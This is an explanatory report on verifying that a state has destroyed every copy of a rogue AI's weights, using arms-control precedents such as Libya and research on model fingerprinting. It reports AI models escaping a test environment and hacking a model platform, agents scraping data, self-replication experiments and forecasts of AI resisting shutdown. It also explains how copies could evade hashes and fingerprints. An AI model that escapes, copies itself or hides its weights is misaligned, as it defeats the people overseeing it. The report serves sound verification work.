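# Verifying that a host state has destroyed every copy of a rogue AI

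## What a host state would be asked to destroy

To verify the destruction of a rogue AI, outside inspectors would have to establish that a state has erased every copy of an AI system that has escaped human control. The methods come mostly from arms control, where inspectors have spent decades checking whether governments gave up the weapons they claimed to have given up, but the object to be destroyed is now a computer file. No inspectorate has yet attempted this, so the subject so far consists of precedents, research on how states could verify agreements about AI, and a good deal of inference from both.

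A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A United Nations scientific panel chose a broader definition in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, covering cases where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. The choice of definition matters to a government deciding how much pressure to apply, but an inspector's job is much the same under either.

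A host state is any state with copies of the rogue AI stored or running on its territory, whether or not its government wants them there. The term covers a state whose government stole the system as well as one whose government has never heard of it.

### Weights, and why a copy is as good as the original

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer feeds the program enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output. The weights hold whatever the model has learned. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, describe them as "the internal settings that shape how a model responds". The program is often generic and public, but the weights are hard to get, and anyone who has them and enough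 hardware can run the model.

To run a model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of one or more processors, which combine them with the incoming text and produce the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A stored copy is the weights saved on a disk or other medium, and it needs no power. A running copy is the weights loaded on processors and in use. It needs electricity and machines, usually a rack of specialised ones if the model is large. Cutting the power ends a running copy but leaves intact the stored copy it was loaded from, so a state that has switched a system off still has to destroy the stored copy.

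Because weights are digital, every copy is identical to the first, and no wear or serial number distinguishes the original. An inspector can confirm that two copies match by comparing their hashes, short strings computed from each file that change if a single bit of the file changes. Training a large model takes months of computing on expensive machines, but a copy can be used without repeating any of that work. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study of how such models might reproduce and evolve, notes that a model that copies its own model file passes on its weights directly and skips training. A holder who destroys one copy but keeps another therefore loses almost nothing.

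### How big the file is

The size of the file follows from two numbers, the count of parameters (the individual weights) and the number of bits that store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored at eight bits, or one byte. Sixteen bits would double that, and four bits would halve it, usually with some loss of quality. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. Moonshot stores most of them at four bits, and the published files come to roughly 600 gigabytes rather than 500 because some weights keep a higher precision. Smaller models take up proportionally less space, so Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion parameters, would need about 122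 gigabytes at one byte each.

A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized portable drive or a memory card the size of a fingernail. A drive that writes one gigabyte a second would fill up in about 17 minutes. Sending the same file over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours. The leading closed developers do not usually publish parameter counts, so a rogue system from one of their laboratories could be several times larger, but even five terabytes fits on a single hard disk.

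### A person, a weapon and a file

International demands to give something up have usually concerned people or weapons, and both are easier for an inspector than a file.

In April 1999 Libya handed over Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah, whom Scottish prosecutors had charged with the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. They flew to the Netherlands to stand trial before a Scottish court. Once officials there had checked their identities, nobody needed to search Tripoli, because each man could be in only one place. The UN Security Council suspended its sanctions on Libya as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the two had arrived. Libya still had other demands to meet, but the evidence that it had met this one was complete within a day.

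Inspectors have to count weapons, since a state that surrenders ten may have made twelve. Nuclear weapons are easier to count because they require material that can be traced. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, uses a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, above which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This material has to come from a reactor or an enrichment plant, which keeps operating records and sheds particles that a laboratory can find years later. A state that gives up the plant also gives up the means of making more. When Libya dismantled its weapons programme in 2003 and 2004, aircraft and a ship carried the equipment away, and Libya would have had to buy it all again to restart.

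None of this carries over well to weights. An inspector can identify a surrendered file by its hash more reliably than a passport officer can identify a person, but a match shows only that the state had a copy, not how many others there are. Replacing a copy takes a drive and a quarter of an hour. Nor can the inspector draw up a material balance, the account in which everything made or imported must equal what was used, destroyed and kept, because making another copy uses up nothing except disk space.

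The hash also helps only when the inspector has the file. A running copy that the inspector can reach only from outside is harder to identify, and what it says about itself is poor evidence. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, investigated a large group of AI agents (models that take actions on a computer, such as browsing and running code) on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. Some of the agents said they were Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, but the investigators judged that they were probably mistaken.

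### How real the case is

As of November 2026, no public report describes a state harbouring a rogue AI or receiving a demand to destroy one. The recorded incidents are smaller, though several happened that year.

In the best-known rogue AI incident, two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI's rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days* (Sakellariadis, Miller and Nickel, 2026) reports Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses this attack as its running example. It separates breaking in and breaking out, which have happened, from full escape, which Sourbut calls hypothetical but perhaps nearby. A rogue AI whose weights were on a host state's soil would be a case of full escape.

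Tencent's agents come closest to a case indirectly involving a foreign government. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, they made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese navigation service, and outside researchers traced the traffic to Tencent servers in Hong Kong. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that Tencent then acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior". The agents were Tencent's own test runs, with typical tasks such as finding out which gate of a zoo most visitors use, and nobody had lost a model. The case is still relevant to disclosure because Tencent publicly acknowledged the behavior after outsiders had discovered it.

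Whether a model could carry its own weights abroad is a separate question. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published in May by the AI safety group Palisade Research, reported that language models had copied themselves from one machine to another in tests without human help. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thought the test environments were much less secure than a real company's network, and as far as he knew nobody had done the same outside a test. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very easy to notice. That is a good reason to doubt that a model could spread by itself across monitored networks, but it doesn't apply to a government copying a disk in its own data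 centre.

Some analysts expect the gap to close. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns of "sovereign agents" that could acquire computing power, replicate across networks and resist attempts to shut them down, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news report on his study. He distinguishes them from the agents of the summer of 2026, which overstepped while carrying out a task. *On the Loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, lists the ability to move its weights between infrastructure providers among the marks of a self-sovereign AI, and suggests that today's leading systems may already be capable enough. These are forecasts, but a model could also reach a host state without any new abilities if spies stole its weights and their government then lost control of them.

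Planning for the aftermath of a loss of control is limited. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments lacked a common framework for analysing and responding to such events. In Gruetzemacher's plan, responders first contain the system by cutting off the networks, power and computing it depends on, then eliminate it, and only then lift the containment, since lifting it earlier would return them to the original problem. The plan depends on somebody knowing that the elimination is complete. Gruetzemacher does not cover geopolitics, but he notes that a system entrenched across borders would require either coordination between states or violations of their sovereignty. Coordination would have to take the form of a verified promise by the host state to destroy every copy.

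### Why a copy might survive the promise

A government could agree to destroy a rogue AI and still have reasons to keep it, most obviously that it could be useful. A system that has evaded its developer and broken into other people's computers has shown skills that a military cyber command would want. Unlike a stolen password, it remains useful after a victim discovers the break-in.

A host state might also keep a copy as leverage. Ding and Anderson report that China's commerce ministry has proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and they quote an analyst, Charles Li, who says that Beijing increasingly views such capabilities as "strategic assets". Li was speaking of ordinary commercial models under their makers' control, so his remark is not evidence that China or any other state would shelter a rogue AI. In his view, though, a major government values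 the underlying capability, and a state that does so has a motive to keep a copy for a later bargain.

A government might also sincerely want to keep a copy for study, since investigators need one to learn what the AI did and how to recognise related systems. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face attack. Sakellariadis and colleagues report that it described the unreleased model as "deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access". Encrypting a file preserves it, and OpenAI does not claim in the quoted words to have deleted anything. A host state could cite that precedent and ask why it should be held to a stricter rule than the developer.

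A host state may also not know which copies are on its territory. Most computers there belong to companies and private people, many of whom rent them out to customers abroad, and routine backups multiply files automatically. Owners can also miss what happens on their own machines. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, even though it was monitoring its own machines. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices. Small models can even run, very slowly, on household electronics. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, describes an Anthropic experiment in which fifteen Android TV boxes at about $55 each jointly ran a model of 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens a second. A hundred-word answer would take nearly six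 minutes at that speed, but such devices could still store weights, which requires no speed.

So a government can tell the truth as it knows it and still be wrong. Inspectors in other fields face the same problem, and they check a state's declaration of what it holds, held or destroyed for both correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. An honest host state that didn't know about every copy would make a correct but incomplete declaration.

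### The stages of verification

Before touching any machine, inspectors would agree with the state on what counts as a copy and what evidence would prove its destruction. The state would then declare what it holds, and the inspectors would take custody of the listed items so that nobody could duplicate or swap them before they are erased. Inspectors would be present for the erasure. If the state had already wiped its disks alone, they would have to reconstruct what happened from whatever records and hardware remained.

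All of that concerns copies the state has declared. Inspectors would search for undeclared ones by other means, including interviews, documents, intelligence and access to places the state did not name. A stored copy can sit in a drawer indefinitely, so inspectors would also have to watch for someone loading it onto processors. It then becomes a running copy, which is dangerous and easier to notice. Residual doubt is the probability that an undeclared copy still exists after every check. The inspectors can estimate it, but the governments that made the demand have to decide how much of it they will accept before they call the state compliant.

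## Setting the terms: what counts as a copy and what counts as proof

A host state that agreed to destroy "the AI" could wipe the file its engineers had downloaded, keep a compressed version of the same model, and report that it had complied. Before any visit, inspectors would therefore want written terms that list the objects the state must give up, explain how to recognise each one, and set a standard for judging the state's account. They also need a freeze on the state's machines while the two sides negotiate the other terms.

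### What the state would have to give up

A full list would cover at least these objects:

- Exact copies of the weights, including backups, copies loaded on running machines and drives in a drawer.
- Altered copies. Engineers compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or by cutting out the less useful weights (pruning). They also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new text, or merge it with other models by blending the weights. The result usually keeps most of the original's abilities.
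- Partial and encrypted files. Developers often split a large model across many files, and a holder could scatter them. An encrypted copy is useless without its key, so the key belongs on the list too.
- Training checkpoints, the snapshots that a developer saves during training in case a machine fails. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model.
- Models trained on the rogue AI's outputs. Researchers call this distillation: a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher".
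- The stored memory of its agents, meaning the notes, plans, logs and passwords that an agent's software saves between sessions.

Few states could argue that a checkpoint or a compressed file falls outside the ban, because each is still a set of weights that someone can load and run. Distilled models are harder to include. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs. If the rogue AI had been a commercial product before it escaped, a clause against every model that ever learned from it could cover much of the host state's own AI industry. A narrower clause would ban only models deliberately trained on the rogue AI's outputs after the escape. Inspectors would then have to establish dates and intentions, mostly from records and interviews.

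Agent memory is text that does nothing by itself, but another model could read it, use any passwords in it and carry on with a half-finished plan. Investigators would want the same files as evidence, so the sensible term is that the state hands them over and then deletes its own copies.

### What a hash can find

Hashing can find exact copies. A common hash function, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes, and the chance that two different files produce the same result is negligible. Inspectors who have the hash of the rogue AI's file could run a program that compares it with the hash of every file on the state's disks. They would not learn what the other files contain, so the method is fairly easy for a government to accept.

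Any change to a file, even an innocent one, defeats hash matching. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes how the usual tool for converting a model to GGUF, a popular distribution format, reorders some rows of the weights in one common model family. The conversion doesn't change what the model can do, but the new file has a completely different hash. Encryption also changes the hash. Hashing a file in fixed-size pieces would catch incomplete copies and copies with a small edit, but quantization changes every piece.

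### Fingerprints and their error rates

To identify altered copies, inspectors would need a fingerprint, a set of measurements that stays roughly the same when someone modifies a model. Most fingerprinting research is aimed at copyright disputes, in which a company suspects that a rival is using a disguised copy of its model.

The simplest fingerprint lines up each weight in one model with its counterpart in the other and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

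similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 for lists that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes it. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a roughly four-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B with the full-precision original and got 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 56 models from seven families. Each family had eight members, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. The study paired each of 14 source models with every other model, giving 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, and counted any similarity of 0.5 or more as a match. PCS, which compares weights directly, could not read one quantized format, so it was tested on slightly fewer pairs.

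| Method | What it compares | Related pairs caught | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights directly | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Quantities from the weights that reordering leaves unchanged | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal activity along chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns on paired prompts | 100% | 71.4% |
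| TrFP | How activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

REEF, CREF and AttnDiff all failed badly on unrelated models. Part of the cause is statistical. With 200 test inputs and 8,192 dimensions, the usual similarity measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, while a corrected version gave 0.001. Even with the correction, seven independently trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Models that learn from similar text seem to develop similar internal activity. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports a similarity of at least 0.9879 for every pruned copy tested, but unrelated models averaged 0.751 on the same measure. An inspector using it could mistake an ordinary domestic chatbot for a copy of the rogue AI and wrongly accuse the state of hiding it.

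TrFP, which Tang and colleagues designed, measures movement. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers, h. For each test prompt TrFP records the relative size of each layer's adjustment:

ρ = |h after the layer − h before it| ÷ |h before it|

It also records how ρ changes from one layer to the next and how far h has moved from its starting point. Reordering the weights changes none of these. TrFP also recognised heavily pruned copies that the direct comparison of weights missed almost completely.

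The method's perfect score comes from its own designers and needs some discounting. Zero errors in 672 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.45% if the pairs were independent, but they weren't, so the rate could be higher. At 0.45%, a scan of 10,000 model files could wrongly flag 45. The largest models in the comparison had 14 billion parameters, and a rogue AI might have a trillion. To take the measurements, inspectors would have to load the suspect model on processors and briefly run what may be the rogue AI. The test prompts must also stay secret, because a state that knew them could train its copy to react differently.

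Methods that read only a model's weight file need neither a running copy nor secret prompts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that identified every related pair among the 210 pairings of 21 models, even after long fine-tuning. The tests give exact p-values, the probability that two models with separate random starting weights would resemble each other at least this strongly. The p-values are exact only under certain assumptions about how the developers trained the models, and they are not exact in the version of the test built to withstand tampering.

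Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found the right parent for all 13 models it scored and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file and needs no specialised processor. But it returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. A state could do the same to try to hide a copy.

Fingerprints trace ancestry, so if the rogue AI began as an open-weight model, the public original and every harmless model built on it would match too. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 model pairs and found that earlier methods gave descendants of one base model scores close to 1 whatever their later training. Their alternative score is based on the angles between the main directions in two models' weight matrices. One model's score fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as the researchers increased the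 fine-tuning data tenfold, and an official version of another model scored only 0.184. An inspector might use this method to separate the rogue AI from other models with the same base, though a holder who kept training the copy would lower its score too.

Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool partly in response to a commercial dispute that suggests how governments might react to such a finding. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, where unrelated models typically scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the connection, the analysis was taken offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. So before anyone has a result to defend, the terms of an inspection should name the method, the threshold, the unrelated models used as a baseline and the laboratory that will repeat the test.

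Sometimes inspectors will be able to query a model but not obtain its file. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model was derived from a possible parent. The test sends both models the same random prompts and checks whether they produce the same next token more often than the suspect does with a set of unrelated models. On more than 600 small models, 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true descendants. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect similarities between models that were not related by descent. The researchers did not try it against an owner hiding a model's origin, as a defiant host state would. A match could justify a visit, but it would be weak grounds for declaring a violation.

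Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, because the student shares no weights with its teacher. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, instead compares a suspect with two groups of "shadow" models, one trained on a teacher's reasoning and the other on independent reference answers, to see which group the suspect resembles. This worked in a small test, though suspects trained on a paraphrase of the teacher's text fell between the groups until the researchers trained new shadows on paraphrased text as well. To apply this method to a rogue AI, inspectors would have to run the AI, collect its text and train a batch of students on it, which would create more of the objects on the list.

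Developers could make verification easier by marking a model in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a signal that a developer plants in a model's outputs so that any other model trained on them carries it. The test for this signal has a calculated limit on false positives. The method in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) plants a marker in the weights themselves, which in tests survived quantization and usually further fine-tuning. Both methods work only if the developer used them before the escape.

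### Keeping something to compare against

To recognise other copies, inspectors need something taken from the rogue AI. Keeping the whole model would be the most useful option, because they could apply any method to it, including ones not yet invented. They could hold it in sealed custody, much as the IAEA put its seals on Libya's nuclear weapon documents. But this is also the most dangerous option, because a thief would get everything the state had given up. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it a tall order to make data centres secure enough for rival governments to trust jointly.

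The developer may well still have the original, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. The terms should say whether the original counts as a copy, because the host state will ask.

At the other extreme, inspectors could keep only 32-byte hashes. Nobody can rebuild a model from these, but they would let inspectors recognise only exact copies.

A fingerprint falls between the two. For a model with 60 layers and 200 test prompts, TrFP would store 36,000 numbers. Tang and colleagues report fingerprints smaller than 0.3 megabytes, and Bin Adil and Aamir's take up about 1.5 megabytes. Neither can be run as a model. But once inspectors have destroyed the original, they cannot take a better fingerprint if someone learns to evade the old one. The best compromise is probably to take several fingerprints based on different measurements, have a second laboratory repeat them, and only then erase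 the reference copy.

All of this assumes that the reference is genuine. A host state that supplied it could hand over a different model, and inspectors would then search for the wrong thing. The reference should therefore come from the developer, unless the host state trained the system itself. In that case, inspectors could at least compare the supplied model's answers with records of what the rogue AI wrote abroad.

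### "Consistent" and "not inconsistent"

The IAEA needed terms for incomplete proof after Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had run a secret nuclear programme, and inspectors tried to establish whether its account was correct and complete. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) defines these terms in its fourth footnote. A state's information is "consistent" if it is internally coherent and agrees with the agency's findings and all the other information the agency has. It is "not inconsistent" if the agency has no credible information that contradicts it but too little to confirm it, perhaps because the events took place many years earlier. The IAEA acknowledges in the footnote that confidence is lower in the second case.

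The IAEA judged Libya's account of its purchases of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) from 2000 onwards to be consistent with the evidence. Inspectors had examined the equipment, taken environmental samples, interviewed Libyan scientists and members of the supply network, and obtained payment and shipping records. Few documents survived from a foreign expert's work in Libya between the early 1980s and 1992, and the IAEA used the weaker phrase "not inconsistent" for Libya's account of that work. It used the same phrase for the programme as a whole because it could not fully reconstruct some parts, but it still told its board that the reported issues were no longer outstanding.

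For a rogue AI, inspectors would probably reach different findings on the two halves of the state's declaration. They can check that a listed copy existed and that the state erased it, using the hash, the custody record, the machine's logs and the operators' accounts. If these agree, "consistent" is a fair finding. A claim that no other copy exists will rarely deserve more than "not inconsistent", because making an extra copy uses up no material that would show as missing in the accounts. Complete logs of every read from one storage machine might justify "consistent" for that machine. Governments should decide beforehand whether they will accept the weaker finding on completeness, and what access the state must give in return. Libya, for example, gave inspectors more access than its legal obligations required.

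The agreement also has to define "consistent". Bin Adil and Aamir use "statistically consistent" for a fingerprint match that falls short of proof, but the IAEA uses "consistent" for the stronger of the two findings.

A state being inspected needs protection too. In resolution 1284 of 1999, the UN Security Council demanded that whatever Iraq still had to do be "clearly defined and precise". The resolution also created an inspectorate, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which interpreted the phrase in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), its catalogue of open questions. UNMOVIC believed that the Council wanted to protect Iraq against "moving of the goalposts", with inspectors asking for more evidence each time Iraq supplied what they had first requested. Inspectors looking for copies of an AI would be more tempted to do this, because they can always imagine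 one more copy of a file.

So the demand should name the storage systems, the dates for which the state must produce access logs, the serial numbers of the drives it must surrender and the administrators it must make available for interview, rather than ask the state to "account for all copies." UNMOVIC often found it hard to list every way of settling an open question, though describing the question was easy enough. A dishonest state could also use a very exact list to work out which records to forge. One way to deal with these problems is to fix the tasks in advance and let inspectors reopen a finished one only when credible new information contradicts the state's account.

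### Freezing the machines first

In June 1991 Iraq blocked inspectors at two sites and removed banned equipment, which the IAEA later recovered. Recovering a file proves much less, because the state may have copied it in the meantime. The time a copy takes is easy to work out:

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ link speed

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a link of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A version compressed to half the size takes under seven minutes. A state with 24 hours' notice of an inspection could make 108 full-size copies one after another.

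A freeze would have to start as soon as the demand is made, and the state's own staff would have to carry it out. They would disconnect the machines that hold the weights from every outside network but leave them powered on, because working memory may contain encryption keys that would be lost without power. They would stop automatic backups, which make new copies, and automatic log deletion, which destroys the record of old ones. The state would send inspectors a hash of each log file the same day, so that they could detect any later edit.

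Some data centres must stay online because hospitals or banks depend on them. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of AI chips so that they can answer users but cannot join a large training run. This would also slow an AI's escape, since sending a terabyte at one megabit a second takes about 93 days. It would not stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a drive, so inspectors would also need cameras and seals as soon as they arrived. Gaps in this monitoring are hard to repair afterwards, as the IAEA learned when it lost continuity of knowledge in Iran.

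A freeze is mainly useful for preserving evidence of copying that took place before the demand arrived, since it comes too late to prevent that copying. The most useful logs begin on the day the weights reached the country. Inspectors should also quickly request records that the host state does not control, such as those of foreign network operators and cloud companies, because many firms delete theirs within weeks.

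## Removing the object with the state's help: Libya

Libya is about the closest inspectors have come to a best case. Its government announced that it would give up its weapons programmes, showed them to foreign experts and let those experts take most of the equipment out of the country. The removal took about three months. The IAEA did not finish checking Libya's account of its nuclear programme until September 2008, nearly five years after the announcement. Some of the chemical weapons became known only after the government fell.

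### Three months of removal

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Its officials had been talking in secret with the American and British governments since March. In October those governments had a cargo ship, the BBC China, diverted while it was taking centrifuge parts to Libya, and American intelligence officers showed their Libyan counterparts photographs of the cargo. Tobey, in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, argues that such intelligence persuaded the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed against adversaries who seemed to know everything. Paula DeSutter, the State Department official in charge of verification, told American senators in *Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter* (2004) that Libya had already shown its centrifuges to American and British experts by the day of the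 announcement.

Libya then briefed the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, on 20 December, and nine days later gave the agency a four-page "time line" of more than 20 years of unreported nuclear work. It also agreed to act at once as if it had ratified the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places beyond a state's declared nuclear sites. Inspectors had used this right, called complementary access, eight times by September 2008, and the IAEA reported that Libya cooperated fully each time.

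In January 2004, IAEA inspectors inventoried and sealed the sensitive items, and American and British personnel then helped to remove them under the agency's supervision (IAEA, 2004). The weapon documents left by air that month. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* gives the weight of the documents and components removed as 55,000 pounds, or about 25 tonnes. A ship took away more than 1,000 tonnes of further equipment, including missiles and their launchers, and Russia took back over 15 kilograms of highly enriched reactor fuel. On 24 February, ElBaradei said that all the sensitive parts of the nuclear weapons programme had gone, according to Reuters' *International Atomic Energy Agency Says It Is Ready to Assist Libya*. In early March, however, his inspectors were still watching centrifuge equipment leave.

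That same month one more container of centrifuge parts arrived in Libya. It had been aboard the BBC China, and the authorities who seized the ship had overlooked it. Libya reported the container and sent it out of the country, but the inspectors depended on Libya to tell them about it. The same could happen with an AI's weights if a scheduled backup delivered a new copy a week after the host state had declared everything.

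Taking the equipment away also preserved it as evidence. Inspectors could still examine every centrifuge part in the United States, and they used the parts to check Libya's account. By contrast, Libya began flattening its empty chemical bombs with bulldozers in February 2004, while an American and British team filmed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty banning such weapons, urgently asked Libya to stop until OPCW inspectors arrived.

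The nuclear procedure is the better model for a rogue AI. Inspectors would seal the drives and servers, move them out of the state's reach, copy the logs, look for signs that the weights had already been copied, and only then erase them. The drawback is that the weights would exist a little longer, in the inspectors' custody.

### Checking the purchases

Libya had bought nearly all its nuclear technology abroad, often through middlemen, so the IAEA could compare Libya's account with what the sellers knew. The comparison worked best for uranium concentrate, a powder that mills make from ore. Libya declared it had imported 2,263 tonnes from Niger between 1978 and 1981, and documents from the two producers confirmed the total. Libya said it had since exported only about 100 kilograms to the Soviet Union and used less than 40 kilograms in experiments.

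The inspectors also checked the powder itself. Libyan staff spent months rearranging the drums to make them accessible, and in July 2004 the IAEA counted 6,367, the number Libya had declared. It tested a random 160 with instruments that detect uranium from outside the drum, then weighed and sampled another 23. The weights matched Libya's records, and laboratory tests later confirmed the contents.

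If a fraction f of the drums had held something else, and the instruments never made a mistake, the chance that n random tests would miss all of them is roughly:

chance of missing = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the drums were false, 160 tests would miss them all about 4% of the time. If 1% were false, the chance of missing them all would be 20%. That was good enough for uranium concentrate because one drum held about a quarter of a tonne of uranium, containing less than 2 kilograms of uranium-235, far below the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold.

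Inspectors could sample wiped drives in the same way, but missing a single drive would matter far more. If a state surrendered 6,367 drives and one still held the weights, a random sample of 160 would include that drive only about one time in 40. So inspectors would have to read every drive or destroy them all.

The producers' documents also have a partial counterpart. The developer from which a rogue AI escaped might have network logs showing the date of the transfer, the number of bytes and the address that received them. Inspectors could check the host state's account against these logs and catch a state that admitted to one transfer when the logs showed two. But the logs would give only a minimum number of copies, because the state could have made more after the first one arrived. In Libya, sellers' records gave inspectors a maximum, since the country could not have more imported uranium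 than it had bought.

A hardware manufacturer could confirm how many drives it delivered to a data centre, and inspectors could then ask to see each one by serial number. If the manufacturer delivered 48 and the racks hold 40, the state has to explain the missing eight. This would not catch an official who copied the AI onto a portable drive bought in a shop.

Records were much thinner where the supplier was a criminal. Libya got its uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, through the smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Three cylinders holding about 2 tonnes in total arrived in September 2000 and February 2001. Libya had first discussed buying 20 tonnes, so the inspectors needed to know whether the other 18 had ever come. They interviewed Libyan officials and members of the network, who agreed that only the three cylinders had arrived.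 The IAEA rated Libya's statement "not inconsistent" with its findings, the weaker of its two verdicts. Chemists also compared impurities in the material with old databases to find its origin, but found no match. If thieves brought a rogue AI to a host state, inspectors would likewise be relying on the word of officials and criminals.

In 2002 Libya obtained about 16 kilograms of uranium compounds for its laboratories, most of it in bottles labeled as other chemicals. Analysis showed that the contents were depleted uranium. Libya named a company as the seller, and the authorities of the country where that company claimed to be based said the labels were false. An inspector looking for weights should likewise not rely on file names, but check the files' contents with a fingerprint, as described in the previous section.

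### Particles, payments and witnesses

Libya said that it had never put nuclear material into its centrifuges, but samples from the floor of a test area and from several pieces of equipment contained particles of enriched uranium. Either Libya had enriched uranium in secret or the equipment was already contaminated when it arrived. At least one casing had been in use in the supplier's country until 1987. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some of its own centrifuge components. After its laboratory sampled them, the agency concluded that the evidence was consistent with Libya's account.

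Running a model leaves no comparable trace on a processor. Storage devices retain more, because ordinary deletion often leaves fragments of a file behind. Inspectors who found fragments of the rogue AI's file would face the same ambiguity as in Libya. Companies buy second-hand drives and rent out servers that earlier customers have used, so the fragments would not prove that the present owner had put the file there. Settling the matter would require help from the previous owner, perhaps in another country, and that help could be slow. Pakistan's components arrived almost a year and a half after Libya's announcement.

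Inspectors found the parts for Libya's more advanced type of centrifuge in unopened boxes, which supported its statement that nobody had assembled or tested them. A similar check is possible for solid-state drives, many of which keep a running total of the data ever written to them. A drive whose total is close to zero cannot have held a terabyte of weights, but an inspector would first have to be satisfied that nobody had reset the total.

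Libya also gave the IAEA details of its payments to the Khan network, which the agency could compare with shipping papers and deliveries. Payment records would help inspectors if a government had bought stolen weights or rented the computing power to run them, but they could learn nothing from the records about copies made later.

People were the most productive source. The inspectors interviewed Libya's scientists, members of the network and employees of middlemen, and they had statements from Iranian scientists who had seen Libya's undelivered equipment in storage in Dubai. Inspectors searching for copies of an AI's weights could use this kind of evidence almost unchanged, because people administered the servers, held the passwords and may have carried a drive out of the building. Still, the people who do the work may know little about it. The IAEA traced engineers who had designed nuclear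 plants for Libya in 1986. They knew that the job was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but nobody had told them who the client was.

If an AI had copied itself, there might be no human witness. Inspectors could instead use the notes and logs its agents saved, but they would have to check these against network records, since an agent can be wrong about what it did.

### The documents that Libya could have copied

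The weapon documents were the part of Libya's programme most like a file of weights. Libya said it had received them from the network in late 2001 or early 2002 and had done nothing with them. They went to the United States under IAEA seal, and in 2008 they were still in sealed storage outside Libya. Specialists examined the paper to find out where it came from and when it was printed, and interviews revealed the likely origin of most of the contents.

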